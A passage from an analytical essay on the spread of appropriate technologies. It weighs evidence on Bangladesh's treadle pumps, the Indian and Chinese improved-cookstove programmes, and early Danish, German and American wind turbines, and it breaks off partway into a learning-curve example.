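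Heierli estimates that donors spent roughly $7 million on IDE's work in Bangladesh over fifteen years. Polak later put donor investment at $12 million, a figure that appears in the Post Carbon Institute's *The Power of a Radically Affordable Irrigation Pump* (2012). Dividing these sums by the 1.3 million pumps sold nationally by 2000 gives an apparently low cost of $5 to $9 a pump.

That calculation credits IDE with every pump in the country. VOA's *Activist Paul Polak Inspires Others with Low Tech Solutions for Poverty* did the same, reporting that Polak's organisation had sold one and a half million. The case study, which IDE helped to produce, gives IDE a much smaller role. IDE worked mainly in three areas that made up 30 per cent of national sales, or about 390,000 pumps, and its share there never passed half. Dividing the donors' spending by all the pumps sold in those areas gives $18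 to $31 each. Dividing it by IDE's share of them gives at least $36 to $62. A farmer paid $20 to $26 for a pump with its well, so donors may have spent more to sell some pumps than the buyers paid for them.

The right figure depends on how many pumps farmers would have bought without IDE. The films and plays must have sent some customers to copyists, and IDE deserves credit for those sales. But RDRS was selling the pump before IDE arrived, and some of the growth would have happened anyway. Nobody seems to have compared similar districts with and without the promotion, so the answer could lie almost anywhere between $5 and $62.

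### Did the pump make farmers richer?

Polak claimed that each pump raised a family's net income by about $100 a year. To test this, Shah and colleagues surveyed 2,357 households in 1998 in six places, four in eastern India, one in Nepal and one in Bangladesh. (*Pedaling out of Poverty*, Shah's short version, rounds the number of households up to about 3,000.) Only 300 of the households owned a treadle pump, 110 of them in two Bangladeshi villages. The other households owned diesel pumps, farmed without a pump or had no land.

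Treadle pump owners generally grew more valuable crops and got higher yields. In the Bangladeshi village that had used the pump longest, their dry-season rice yielded 1.6 times as much as their neighbours'. Shah and colleagues concluded that $100 a year was "a conservative estimate". They estimated that the pump returned five dollars for every dollar spent and paid for itself in about a year.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. Shah and colleagues admit that they had not designed the survey to measure income. They estimated it from crops and yields at average local prices, deducting an allowance for inputs but nothing for the family's own labour. They estimate that treadling paid 1.5 to 2.5 times the market wage, so the labour was probably worthwhile. The ratio of 5 comes from a 1997 consultancy report on irrigation in North Bengal, in India. The equivalent ratio for Bangladesh,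 from a 1991 study that Barnes co-wrote, was 3.4. IDE and the Swiss aid agency paid for the 1998 survey.

One of the studies they cite did compare income before and after the purchase, by asking 100 owners in Nepal to remember. About 40 per cent had gained $70 a year or less, another 40 per cent between $70 and $110, and the remaining 20 per cent more. Most of them probably gained less than $100, so the estimate looks about right for the better farmers and a little high for the typical one.

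A survey like this also cannot show that the pump caused the difference, because people chose whether to buy one and the early buyers were not typical. In the Indian districts they had 15 to 66 per cent more land than average, and some belonged to communities that had grown vegetables for generations. They might have done better than their neighbours with any pump, or with none. They also gave plenty of fertiliser and care to the plot they watered with the pump, so the yield comparison is between their best plot and other people's ordinary fields. The Nepali farmers' memories avoid some of these problems, but they can't separate the effect of the pump from that of anything else that improved over the same years.

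The total benefit may also be smaller than individual owners' gains suggest. In one North Bengal village, many owners planted cabbages and tomatoes at the same time, the price collapsed, and some fed the cabbages to their cattle. IDE entered new areas one after another, so it could have surveyed villages it had not yet reached and used them for comparison. This would have cost little compared with the advertising.

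The national totals need a further discount. Heierli's figure of $100 million a year assumes a million farmers earning $100 each, but sales include replacements. Shah and colleagues thought that no more than 700,000 to 800,000 pumps were working. Even that may be too many. If half the pumps last two years and the rest five to seven, sales of 100,000 a year keep only 350,000 to 450,000 in use, unless farmers are good at repairing them. (Downing gives $120 million as the total income for the whole period from 1986 to 1999, which is hard to square with either estimate.)

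If, on a cautious estimate, 400,000 pumps each earned their owners $70 a year, the total would be $28 million a year, more than twice the higher estimate of donors' total spending over fifteen years. The promotion would still have been a good use of money even if most buyers would have found the pump without it.

### The diesel engine

The Water and Sanitation Program listed what a Bangladeshi farmer could buy in 2000, when a dollar was worth 50 taka:

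| Device | Price in taka | Price in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Swing basket | 100 | 2 |
| Dhon, a pivoted scoop | 500–750 | 10–15 |
| Treadle pump, installed | 1,000–1,300 | 20–26 |
| Number 6 hand pump | 3,000–3,500 | 60–70 |
| Chinese 3-horsepower diesel pump, installed | 9,000–10,000 | 180–200 |

In 1984 the treadle pump filled a gap between the scoop and a $500 diesel pump. By 2000 a diesel pump cost less than half that, which was still about eight times the price of a treadle pump. But motorised shallow wells typically supplied around ten times as much water, without foot labour.

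The price fell largely because the government lifted import restrictions on Chinese engines in the late 1980s. *Rural and Agricultural Mechanization* (Biggs and Justice, 2015) explains that Bangladesh had restricted them because officials thought them inferior. The Chinese engines were lighter and cheaper than the Japanese and Indian ones, and they spread fast once the restrictions ended. Biggs and Justice call them "good enough", and farmers evidently agreed. The officials had made much the same mistake as IDE made with its sturdy pumps.

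Bangladesh had 67,103 shallow tubewells, the narrow wells these engines usually served, in 1984 and 223,588 in 1989. The number reached only 325,360 in 1996, then rose to 1.18 million in 2006 and 1.43 million in 2010. By 2013, according to Qureshi and colleagues, diesel engines drove more than 90 per cent of the country's irrigation pumps.

Charities did not put on plays to promote diesel engines. Traders imported the engines, local mechanics adapted them, and Biggs and Justice find that formal engineering departments contributed little. But the engines did have some official help. The government had favoured shallow groundwater since the 1970s, and officials, donors and charities spent five to ten years trying out different machines before the restrictions were lifted. Lifting the restrictions was also a policy, and probably a much cheaper one than the marketing campaign.

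The engines also solved the problem of tiny plots in a way that Schumacher's supporters had not emphasised. A farmer with half an acre could buy an hour's water from a neighbour with a bigger machine instead of owning a small one. A diesel pump shared among eight farms costs each of them about as much as a treadle pump. The same engine could also power a boat, a thresher or a two-wheeled tractor, and its owner could sell those services too, whereas a treadle pump did one job for one family.

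Polak argued that the treadle pump helped bring this about, because the roughly 250,000 farmers who earned an extra $500 a year from it could afford engines. This did happen in some places. A manufacturer in Natore told Heierli that his treadle pump sales were heading for saturation because so many of his customers had switched to diesel. But it can't be the main explanation. Biggs and Justice describe small engines spreading through Vietnam in the 1960s, well before the treadle pump existed, and cheap Chinese engines would have found buyers in Bangladesh anyway.

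Competition from diesel pumps only partly explains how well the treadle pump sold. The treadle pump faced less of that competition in eastern India, where the smallest diesel pump on sale had 5 horsepower, but IDE and others had sold only about 200,000 in India and Nepal by 2000, against a supposed market of 10 million. Shah and colleagues suspect that IDE's Indian branch held sales back by offering a single expensive brand. The branch had also started ten years later than in Bangladesh, and subsidies for diesel pumps hurt its sales in some districts. The boom in Bangladesh owed a good deal to its many competing workshops, and IDE could not reproduce it elsewhere.

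### Overtaken, but not a failure

The treadle pump paid for itself within about a year, so it seems wrong to judge it by whether it gave Bangladesh a lasting alternative to engines, which it did not. Most buyers got their money back long before they gave up the pump, and those who moved on to diesel did so because they didn't want to spend 700 hours a season treadling. In the village that had used the pump longest, the better-off early buyers switched to diesel or bought water, while the poorest adopted the pump several years later and kept using it.

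By 2013 Bangladesh was burning about 4.6 billion litres of diesel a year to lift groundwater, at a cost of some $4 billion, and water tables were falling where farmers pumped hardest. This hurts people who still use treadle pumps first, because pumping by foot becomes tiring when the water drops to five metres. But engines also watered most of the dry-season rice, and the harvest grew from 6.8 million tons in 1991 to 18.8 million in 2013, an increase that treadle pumps could hardly have supported.

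The pump also came at a useful time. It sold best in the first half of the 1990s, after diesel engines became legal to import but before most villages had many of them. Without it, several hundred thousand families would have spent those years scooping water by hand, buying it from a water lord or leaving their fields dry until the monsoon.

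## Improved cookstoves in India and China

It is harder to tell whether people use a stove than whether they use a treadle pump, because a family can own a clean stove and still cook most of its meals over the old fire. In the early 1980s the governments of India and China both began putting better stoves into rural kitchens, and together they installed more than 150 million. Few of the Indian stoves lasted, but many of the Chinese ones did.

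### Smoke and firewood

A simple fire wastes most of its fuel. In a traditional Chinese stove, only 10 to 12 per cent of the energy in the wood reached the food, according to bigEE, an energy-efficiency website from Germany's Wuppertal Institute. Wood also burns incompletely because air mixes poorly with the gases it gives off, and the unburnt part escapes as carbon monoxide and fine particles. According to the World Bank, cooking a meal with wood gives off about 26 times as many fine particles as cooking it with bottled gas, and dung and crop waste give off even more.

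In the 1980s, governments worried more about how much wood cooking fires burned than about their smoke. *Clean Cooking* (Timilsina, 2021) reports that wood, dung and other plant fuels supplied 86 per cent of household energy in India and 69 per cent in China in 1990. Many experts feared that cooking fires would strip the forests. *Cleaner Hearths, Better Homes* (Barnes, Kumar and Openshaw, 2012), a World Bank book on the Indian programme, concludes that the direst forecasts were overstated, although some districts did run short of wood.

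An improved stove encloses the fire in mud, cement or metal so that more of the heat goes into the pot. A grate and a small fuel door control the air, and many models have a second opening where another pot catches escaping heat. China's improved stoves turned 20 to 25 per cent of the fuel's energy into useful heat. Doubling the efficiency halves the wood needed for the same meal, and burning less wood makes less smoke. Most designs also had a chimney, which carries the smoke out of the kitchen, but in a crowded village the neighbours then breathe it.

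### India's 34 million stoves

India's National Programme on Improved Chulhas (cooking stoves) began with pilot projects in 1983 and had installed about 34 million stoves by 2002. Technical units in the states designed the stoves, and the ministry in charge approved any fixed mud stove with an efficiency of at least 20 per cent and any portable metal one with at least 25 per cent. Women in the village of Nada helped to develop one early design, and another came from the Indian Institute of Science, where Reddy and his colleagues worked on dung digesters. But most of the stoves were mud with a few steel parts and lasted about two years at best. The rules did not require stoves to vent their smoke until October 2000.

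India's central government paid up to half the price of a stove. In Maharashtra, a two-pot mud stove with a chimney cost 180 rupees, a little under $4, and the household usually paid about three-fifths of that. Families from disadvantaged castes often paid nothing, because village councils covered their share. Over two decades the central government spent about $32 million, or less than a dollar a stove.

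Officials had yearly targets for the number of stoves installed. A survey by the National Council of Applied Economic Research, which evaluated the programme three times, found that installations exceeded the targets by an average of 19 per cent a year between 1988 and 1992, but that only 61 per cent of the stoves were in working condition. Senior officials admitted to the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth that the effort had failed (*Cool reception to ambitious programme*).

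The self-employed village workers who built the stoves were supposed to maintain them free for a year, but they rarely checked them. The council's last evaluation, in 2001, covered 10,000 households with improved stoves. Down To Earth's *National programme on improved chulhas put on ice* reports that only 16 per cent of these households had regular visits from a worker, and 89 per cent did not know whom to ask for repairs. About a quarter had received any training, which averaged 1.6 hours instead of the required full day. Many households complained that the workers had ignored the standard dimensions, and a badly proportioned stove can perform much worse than the model that passed the ministry's test.

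The 2001 evaluation found that 24 per cent of the households were not using their stoves and another 19 per cent had dismantled them. The other 57 per cent were still using them, close to the figures from 1993 and from another survey in 1996. Barnes and colleagues warn that percentages like these can be misleading, because surveys tend to miss stoves that wore out and disappeared. A later national survey found that only 5 per cent of rural households had an improved stove.

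The evaluators also asked owners whether they would install another improved stove if theirs broke, and only 17 per cent said yes. When the question described a stove that lasted longer, made no smoke and burned less wood, 87 per cent said yes. The gap suggests that people disliked this particular stove more than the general idea, though saying yes to a hypothetical stove committed them to nothing. The national programme ended in 2002, and the states could continue the work if they wished. The council then submitted its evaluation, which described widespread corruption, and the ministry suspended at least 70 officials.

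Parts of Maharashtra did much better. The Appropriate Rural Technology Institute, a charity in Pune, trained village potters who already sold traditional stoves. In three districts, 63 of the 73 households surveyed had improved stoves in working order. Families who had paid nothing took the worst care of their stoves, many of which were useless within six months. Some better-off families who had bought theirs outside the programme were still cooking on them after eight or nine years.

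Barnes and colleagues conclude that people who paid nothing for their stoves did not appreciate them, which fits IDE's refusal to subsidise its pumps in Bangladesh. This is probably part of the explanation, but they also point out that better-off families had several cooking devices, so each one got less wear, and that families who had paid nothing could not insist on proper installation. In the village of Murud, the installers left out the cowls that protect the chimney tops and sealed the roofs badly, so the chimneys leaked in the rainy season, and those stoves might have failed whatever the families had paid.

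### China's county contracts

China's National Improved Stove Programme started in 1982 and was far bigger than India's. It supported 860 of the country's roughly 2,100 counties and had installed about 130 million stoves by the early 1990s, according to *China*, a page by Kirk R. Smith, a Berkeley specialist in household smoke. The Ministry of Agriculture claimed that 185 million of the 236 million rural households had improved stoves by 1998, but independent researchers think this is somewhat exaggerated.

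Research institutes under the ministry produced the basic designs, and county energy offices and local builders adapted them to local fuel, materials and cooking. Households paid 83.9 per cent of the cost, regional governments 13.4 per cent and the national government 2.7 per cent. The national money went mainly to research, promotion and coordination.

A Chinese county joined the program by signing a contract with the ministry to finish the work within three years. To pass the inspection that followed, it had to show that more than 90 per cent of its households were using improved stoves with an efficiency above 18 per cent. The inspectors sampled at least 200 homes and tested at least 30 of the stoves by boiling water on them, and nine in ten had to reach the standard. If the inspectors did their job, a county could not pass with stoves that nobody used, though such stoves could be enough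 for an Indian official to meet a target.

China had other advantages besides the inspections. The ministry picked counties that had applied and could afford to contribute, so the first ones were richer than average. Fuel was short in much of the countryside, which gave families their own reason to want a stove that burned less. Around 1990 the government began cutting subsidies to households and helping stove makers instead, and by then many of those makers had customers. In 2011 the World Bank estimated that China had more than 100 million of the 166 million improved stoves in use worldwide. Some of these must be replacements that families bought later, which is a good sign for the programme.

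But the inspectors measured fuel use, not smoke. In one area that researchers assessed afterwards, two-thirds of the stoves had no flue. Many households also switched to coal, which the programme had encouraged in some regions and which also makes dangerous smoke. China therefore got the fuel savings it tested for, but nobody at the time measured whether people were breathing cleaner air.

### The lottery in Odisha

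Surveys of people who own improved stoves are a poor guide to the stoves' effects. In a 1996 survey of rural India, women with improved stoves who gathered firewood spent 1.4 hours a day on it, compared with 2.1 hours for women with traditional stoves. The stoves may have caused the difference, or the families that got them may have lived nearer the trees.

Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone (2016), in *Up in Smoke*, avoided the problem with a lottery. They worked with Gram Vikas, a respected charity that was about to build stoves in Odisha, one of India's poorest states. The trial covered 2,575 households in 44 villages. In each village, a public draw chose a third of households to get stoves first. Another third got them about two years later, and the rest waited until the end. The researchers tracked the households for four years.

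The stove, a two-pot mud model with a chimney, came from the same Pune institute that trained Maharashtra's potters. It cost about $12.50. The family paid about 75 cents of that and supplied the mud and labour. Gram Vikas ran training sessions and paid a promoter in each village to encourage proper use, so this was a better effort than most.

Around 70 per cent of the first winners built a stove within six months, but they kept using their old ones. In the first year, winners cooked only 3.5 more of their roughly 14 weekly meals on a clean stove in good condition than losers did. By the third year the difference had fallen to 1.8 meals. Chimneys clogged and the mud cracked, and many families did not repair the stoves. By the fourth year, about a third of those who had no working stove and had not rebuilt it said they had destroyed it, presumably to make space.

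The team measured how much smoke people inhaled by testing the carbon monoxide in their breath. In the first year the main cooks in winning households had 7.5 per cent less than those in losing households. After that the team could not detect any difference. It found no improvement in lung function, coughs, birth weight or infant deaths. Winners burned as much wood as losers and spent about half an hour more a year on repairs. Even so, 89 per cent of owners said they would recommend the stove, many of them because they believed it used less wood.

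Hanna and colleagues attribute the fading effect to declining use, a natural explanation that doesn't fit the figures perfectly. Gram Vikas repaired the first wave of stoves in the fourth year and use recovered to 4 extra meals a week, yet breath readings did not improve. The first-year result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the later estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size. The safest conclusion is that the stove did little even when it was new.

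The villagers' cooking habits may explain some of this. Before the trial they cooked more than half their meals outdoors and fewer than one a week in an enclosed room, and a chimney helps less when people cook outdoors. The researchers extrapolated that cooking every meal on the new stove would have cut children's carbon monoxide levels by only about 18 per cent.

Better stoves might get better results, but good engineering does not guarantee that people will use them. VoxDev's *Do improved cooking stoves inevitably go up in smoke?* (2020) sets the Odisha result against more hopeful evidence from Senegal. Clark (2017) studied a carefully engineered stove in south-west China that turns processed plant fuel into gas before burning it. Of the 113 homes interviewed, 79 per cent tried it, but in the first few months they lit it on only about 40 per cent of days, and use then fell further.

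### Why the laboratory misled

Laboratory tests measure how much fuel a stove burns to boil a pot of water when a trained person tends it. An Indian cook had to cut her wood to a set size, feed it in steadily, cover the second opening when using only one pot and clean the chimney. In Odisha, only about 60 per cent of the people whose stoves were in good condition said they did everything required. Hanna and colleagues also cite a study in Ghana, where households used less fuel in a supervised cooking test but, eight weeks later, no less in everyday cooking.

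In a trial in Guatemala called RESPIRE, researchers removed most of these problems. They gave families a solid stove with a chimney, costing $100 to $150, and sent fieldworkers every week to inspect it and arrange free repairs. Women's exposure to smoke fell by about 60 per cent. Yet their lung function did not improve, and of six respiratory symptoms only wheezing fell by a statistically significant amount. Doctors did not diagnose significantly fewer cases of pneumonia among the children.

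One explanation is that harm rises steeply with pollution at low levels and then levels off, so going from terrible air to bad air does little for health. Ezzati and Kammen found a somewhat similar pattern in rural Kenya, in figures that the World Bank reprints. Among children under five, the odds of respiratory infection were 2.4 times as high at 200 to 500 micrograms of particles per cubic metre as at less than 200, 4.3 times as high at 1,000 to 2,000, and 4.7 times as high at 2,000 to 3,500.

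Suppose a family cooks everything on an open fire and breathes 3,000 micrograms of smoke. A new stove that cuts smoke by 60 per cent, as in Guatemala, would lower this to 1,200 if the family used it for all its cooking. If the family uses it for only 60 per cent, the stove contributes 60 per cent of 1,200, or 720, and the open fire contributes 40 per cent of 3,000, or 1,200. The total is 1,920, a cut of 36 per cent. The table also includes the same calculation for gas, which gives off one twenty-sixth as much smoke as wood, and applies the Kenyan odds.

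| How the family cooks | Particles (micrograms per cubic metre) | Odds of infection in young children |
|---|---|---|
| All on the open fire | 3,000 | 4.7 |
| 60% on the new stove | 1,920 | 4.3 |
| All on the new stove | 1,200 | 4.3 |
| 60% on gas | 1,270 | 4.3 |
| All on gas | 115 | 1.0 |

Replacing 60 per cent of the cooking with gas does slightly less than replacing all of it with a mediocre wood stove, because the remaining wood fire produces about 95 per cent of the smoke. The family gets most of the benefit only when it puts the fire out for good. (The sum ignores smoke from the neighbours, which would keep the last row well above 115 in many villages.)

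The last row is the most optimistic. The Kenyan figures are observational, and the families with the cleanest air, who cooked with charcoal, may have differed in other ways. A large trial called HAPIN has since tested gas directly. It gave half of its 3,200 pregnant participants in Guatemala, India, Peru and Rwanda a gas stove and 18 months of free fuel. These women used the stove for nearly all their cooking, and their exposure to fine particles was about 24 micrograms per cubic meter, compared with 71 in the other group. But birth weights and rates of severe pneumonia in infants were about the same in both groups.

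The flat curve can't fully explain why the benefits didn't appear, because these women were breathing fairly clean air. The stoves may have arrived too late in pregnancy, or some of the harm that earlier studies attributed to smoke may have come from poverty. Gas still spares women the smoke and the wood-gathering, which are good reasons to want it, but the case that it saves infants is weaker than it looked ten years ago.

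### Gas cylinders and carbon credits

India has since turned to gas. The Ujjwala scheme, which began in 2016, gives poor women a subsidised connection and a first cylinder. The petroleum ministry described the 70 million women who had received a connection as living "smoke-free" lives, but The Quint, an Indian news site, found one of them still cooking on firewood and dung. The Stockholm Environment Institute reports that in one district of Karnataka only 7 per cent of the scheme's households bought enough gas for even half their cooking.

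The ministry's count of connections resembled the earlier count of chulhas, but the subsidy has improved because most of the money now depends on use. In the 2025–26 budget year the government paid 300 rupees towards each refill, for up to nine refills. By 2025 the scheme had reached about 103 million households, which were buying an average of about four and a half cylinders a year, up from three in 2019–20. A rural family needs roughly ten a year to cook with gas alone, so most of these households probably still light a wood fire every day.

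Carbon credits brought private money into stoves. A company hands out stoves, estimates how much carbon dioxide they will save and sells a credit for each tonne to firms that want to offset their own emissions. Hanna and colleagues warned that laboratory tests could make such estimates "extremely misleading".

Suppose a household burns 100 kilograms of wood a month and a stove halves fuel use in the laboratory. The company claims a saving of 50 kilograms. If the household does only 60 per cent of its cooking on the stove, the saving falls to 30. If the stove also saves only 20 per cent in a real kitchen, it falls to 12. If four households in ten have abandoned the stove, the average saving is about 7 kilograms, and the company has claimed about seven times the actual saving. None of these assumptions is extreme by the standards of the Indian surveys. Burning wood adds carbon to the air permanently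 only where the trees don't grow back, so a company that overstates forest loss inflates its credits further.

In 2024 Annelise Gill-Wiehl, Daniel Kammen and Barbara Haya, of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a sample of stove projects had received about nine times as many carbon credits as their savings justified. Project developers disputed the estimate, which depends on contested assumptions about forests. The same researchers found that a method that metered fuel overstated savings by a factor of only about 1.5.

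The Indian ministry and the credit companies both made the mistake of rewarding people for delivering stoves, so the people who reported the results had little to gain from checking whether anyone was cooking on them. China's inspections and India's refill subsidy come closer to rewarding what the programmes were meant to achieve. But a refill shows only that a family burned some gas, not that it stopped burning wood. A family that uses gas for tea and rice but cooks its bread and heats its bathwater on the chulha can claim all nine subsidised refills and still have a smoky kitchen.

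## Wind turbines in Denmark, Germany and the United States

A wind turbine on the grid has a meter, so it is much easier to tell whether it is working than whether a family is cooking on its new stove. After the 1973 oil embargo, several governments paid large engineering firms to build very large turbines, which led to almost no commercial products. During the same years, carpenters, machinists and opponents of nuclear power in Denmark were building small turbines, and most modern turbines descend from theirs.

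Denmark had strong reasons to try wind power. It relied on imported oil for more than 90 per cent of its energy, and its electricity companies wanted to build nuclear power stations instead. Opponents of those stations needed an alternative to propose.

### Carpenters and a school

Christian Riisager, a Danish carpenter, reportedly connected a home-made turbine to the grid in 1975 without asking anybody, and his electricity meter ran backwards. Gipe and Möllerström (2022), in *An overview of the history of wind turbine development*, warn that the story may be apocryphal, but Riisager did later sell 22-kilowatt turbines. He copied their layout, with three blades facing into the wind, from a machine that the engineer Johannes Juul had built at Gedser in 1957 and that ran for ten years. American enthusiasts in the 1970s mostly built or restored household machines for people who wanted to make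 their own electricity, while the Danes built somewhat larger ones and sold the surplus electricity.

Between 1975 and 1978, teachers, students and volunteers at the Tvind School, an unconventional boarding school in Jutland, built what was then the largest wind turbine in the world, with a rotor 54 metres across. They took the main shaft from a ship and the gearbox from a Swedish copper mine. Engineers from the Danish Technical University helped them. The turbine was still running in 2021.

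Tvind's blades mattered more than its turbine. A long blade tends to break where it joins the hub. Ulrich Hütter, a German aeronautical engineer, had solved this by running continuous strands of glass fibre down the blade and wrapping them round the bolt holes. Tvind adopted his method, also used it on a smaller blade, and gave that design away. In 1977 a young entrepreneur, Erik Grove-Nielsen, bought the mould and began selling blades to anyone who wanted to build a turbine. Builders got everything else, including the generator, gearbox and brakes, from ordinary industrial suppliers.

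In the autumn of 1978 two turbines with Grove-Nielsen's blades spun out of control and destroyed themselves. He stopped production until he found a remedy in Juul's old machine, whose blade tips could turn sideways and act as brakes. On the new blades, a spring held each tip in place until the rotor went too fast, and then centrifugal force pushed the tip out and turned it. By 1981 about twenty manufacturers in four countries were using his blade design. One was Vestas, a maker of farm equipment and truck cranes, which bought a complete turbine design from a machine shop and sold thousands of a later version. As with the treadle pump, a simple shared design let many small workshops compete.

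### The large turbines

The American programme began at NASA, which was looking for new work after the moon landings. NASA and the Department of Energy hired companies such as Boeing and General Electric to build a series of turbines called Mod, which grew from 100 kilowatts to more than 3,000. The series took nearly half of all federal spending on wind research in the 1970s, according to *Creating Technological Momentum* (Sovacool and Sawin, 2010). The department's small grants, some of which went to wind projects, were tiny by comparison.

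Large turbines were a sensible goal. A rotor twice as wide sweeps four times the area, and the expected buyers were electricity companies accustomed to power stations of 100 megawatts or more. Modern turbines are very large. The programme's mistake was to start with them before anyone had learned to make a smaller machine reliable.

Germany made the same mistake on a larger scale. Its research ministry brought Hütter out of retirement, and he suggested a 1-megawatt turbine with an 80-metre rotor. The contractor, MAN, built a 3-megawatt machine with a 100-metre rotor and called it Growian, short for the German for "large wind turbine". It was about 55 times as powerful as the biggest turbine then in series production, according to Seifried and Witzel's *Wind power*. The planned tower was too tall for any available crane, so MAN had to ask permission to shorten it. Growian cost nearly twice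 its estimate and ran for 420 hours between 1983 and 1987, about 1 per cent of the time.

Gipe and Möllerström collected the running hours of the large turbines. A selection shows how far apart they were:

| Turbine | Country | Installed | Power (kilowatts) | Hours run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mod-1 | United States | 1979 | 2,000 | None recorded |
| Growian | Germany | 1983 | 3,000 | 420 |
| Mod-2, California | United States | 1982 | 2,500 | 8,658 |
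| Mod-5b | United States | 1987 | 3,200 | 20,561 |
| Nibe B | Denmark | 1980 | 630 | 29,400 |
| Tjæreborg | Denmark | 1988 | 2,000 | 44,000 |
| Tvind | Denmark | 1978 | 1,000 | 103,000 |

Comparing total operating hours favors older machines such as Tvind, but the early American turbines had the same opportunity to accumulate them. Size alone doesn't explain the failures, since Tvind was bigger than Nibe B and outlasted all the other machines. Denmark's official large turbines, Nibe and Tjæreborg, worked fairly well, but the Danish industry didn't grow out of them.

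*Visible winds* (Hesse, 2021) describes how the research ministry and the established energy companies used Growian's failure to argue that renewable energy as a whole was misguided. The companies owned coal and nuclear stations and had little reason to want a rival to succeed. A funder who asks an incumbent to demonstrate its own replacement should probably expect a similar result. The lasting damage seems to have been limited, however, because in the 1990s Germany turned to smaller, Danish-style turbines, required utilities to buy their power, and became the largest market in the world.

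### Money spent and turbines sold

Neij and Andersen (2012), in *A Comparative Assessment of Wind Turbine Innovation and Diffusion Policies*, put Danish public spending on wind research and demonstration up to 1990 at about 47 million euros. Germany spent 227 million, nearly five times as much as Denmark, and the United States spent more than twenty times as much as Denmark. Yet Danish manufacturers had supplied 45 per cent of the world's turbine capacity by 1990, according to Sovacool and Sawin. Their share of the world market in the late 1980s was over 80 per cent according to Andersen and Drejer (2006), in *Systemic Innovation in a Distributed Network*, but that figure probably refers to yearly sales rather than all the turbines standing.

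This comparison, often cited by people who distrust big research programmes, is a little unfair because the 47 million euros excludes the subsidies buyers received. Most of those buyers were in California in the early 1980s, so American taxpayers helped pay for a large part of the Danish industry's growth.

Small size alone does not explain which firms succeeded, since plenty of small American firms built small turbines for California and most of them also failed. Neij and Andersen report that in 1985 only 38 per cent of American-made turbines were working properly, against 98 per cent of Danish ones. Many of the American designers came from aviation and made their machines light and fast. The Danish turbines typically had twice as much mass per square metre swept by the rotor. One American builder, Terry Mehrkam, never fixed the overspeed problem that Grove-Nielsen had fixed in 1978, and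 died trying to stop a runaway turbine.

Hesse writes in *Windwerkerei* that German activists also worked on what they called appropriate technologies between 1975 and 1990, with turbines much like the early Danish ones but less success. Enthusiastic amateurs were not enough either, since Denmark also had a good older design to copy and public supports that Germany and the United States lacked or used badly.

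### The Danish supports, in order

Denmark began by sharing information, which cost very little. A 1976 handbook on sun and wind spread the basic know-how, and Winds of Change, a website on the pioneers, calls it very important. Turbine owners formed an association in 1978 and from 1979 collected the maker and monthly output of every turbine in the country. According to *Introducing the lens of markets-in-the-making to transition studies* (Karnøe, Kirkegaard and Caliskan, 2022), their magazine, *Naturlig Energi*, also published each turbine's breakdowns from 1980. Farmers could then check which brands kept failing before they bought a turbine. In the United States, one research director complained that the only feedback his company got was lawsuits.

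The test station opened in 1978 at Risø, a national laboratory founded for nuclear research. Its engineers published comparative tests and helped manufacturers correct their designs. From the early 1980s, every new turbine in Denmark needed official approval, according to IEA's *Technical certification scheme for the design, manufacture and installation of wind turbines*. Owners could collect a subsidy only after their turbine was built, so they in effect needed approval to get one. The early rules may have been fairly loose, because Heymann and Nielsen (2013), in *Hybridization of Electric Utility Regimes*, date the formal approval system to 1991.

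The Netherlands set up a subsidy and a test station in 1981 but did much worse. Neij and Andersen think this was because the Dutch wanted manufacturers to compete, and so gave them no help improving their turbines. If that is right, testing products does less good than telling the makers how to fix them.

In 1979 the Danish government began paying 30 per cent of the price of a turbine. Its stated aim was to give manufacturers enough orders for series production, not to fund research. As turbines became more reliable and cheaper, the government cut the share to 20 and then 10 per cent, and ended the subsidy around 1989.

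Owners also needed someone to buy their electricity. From 1976 the government made utilities pay for wind power, though at a low price. In the 1980s the utilities and the owners settled terms by voluntary agreement, which Heymann and Nielsen regard as perhaps the most critical requirement of a successful project. The agreement broke down in 1992, and the government fixed the price at 85 per cent of the normal household rate.

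Most of the owners were individuals or members of local cooperatives. They lived near their turbines, had to pay at least 70 per cent of the price themselves, and earned money only when the blades turned. The people who reported breakdowns therefore lost money when turbines failed, unlike the workers who installed India's cookstoves.

### The California wind rush

From 1981 to 1985, federal and state tax credits together covered half the cost of a wind turbine in California. The state also measured the wind in its mountain passes and published the results, and its regulator made utilities offer independent producers standard fixed-price contracts. Gipe and Möllerström argue that the tax credits would not have been enough without the contracts. Investors responded quickly, and more than 95 per cent of the world's new turbines in those years went up in California.

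Many of the turbines they bought were poor. The credits paid for building a turbine whether or not it worked, and developers built turbines to collect the credits. American manufacturers had two-year backlogs and sold designs they had hardly tested. The Danish subsidy also paid for building, so the two countries differed partly in degree. But Danish turbines had already been tested at Risø and had run through several winters on Danish farms. Danish manufacturers supplied about 700 of California's 1,500 megawatts, and at the peak in 1985, European firms shipped more than 2,000 turbines to the United States, according to Wind-Works' *European Experience*.

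Then the federal credit ended and California cut its own to 10 per cent. The market collapsed within a year. Most American manufacturers went out of business, and so did most of the Danish ones, at least for a time. Gipe and Möllerström name Bonus as one of the few Danish firms to escape bankruptcy.

The Danish industry survived partly because it could also sell at home. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *30 Years of Policies for Wind Energy* describes a 1985 agreement under which Danish utilities were to install 100 megawatts by 1990. This was small beside California, and all of Denmark had only about 300 megawatts at the end of the decade, but the agreement kept orders coming until the German market opened. The American makers had no such second market, and the largest of them, US Windpower, lasted until 1996.

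Scholars still disagree about what drove the Danish success. Garud and Karnøe, in *Bricolage versus breakthrough*, credit step-by-step improvement by many people using what they had to hand, and contrast this with the American search for a breakthrough. *Changing the view of wind power development* argues that science-based research came back and was decisive in the long run. The two accounts fit different periods. Craftsmen found a design that worked at 55 kilowatts by learning from breakdowns, but that would be a bad way to develop a turbine of several megawatts.

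### Learning curves

The 30 per cent subsidy rested on the idea that turbines would get cheaper as firms made more of them. A learning curve expresses this as a formula. If a technology's unit cost is *C* when firms have made a certain starting quantity, then its cost when they have made *x* times as much is

*C* × *x*^(−*b*)

The number *b* determines how fast cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies cost by 2^(−*b*), so a 20 per cent fall per doubling means *b* is about 0.32. Doublings come quickly at first, when total output is small, and take much longer later.

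Suppose firms have made 1,000 units of a new machine that costs $200, and an established machine that does the same job costs $100. If the new machine's cost falls by 20 per cent each time total production doubles, it costs $160 after 2,000 units, $128 after 4,000 and $102 after 8,000. It reaches $100 after about 8,600 units, or 3.1 doublings.

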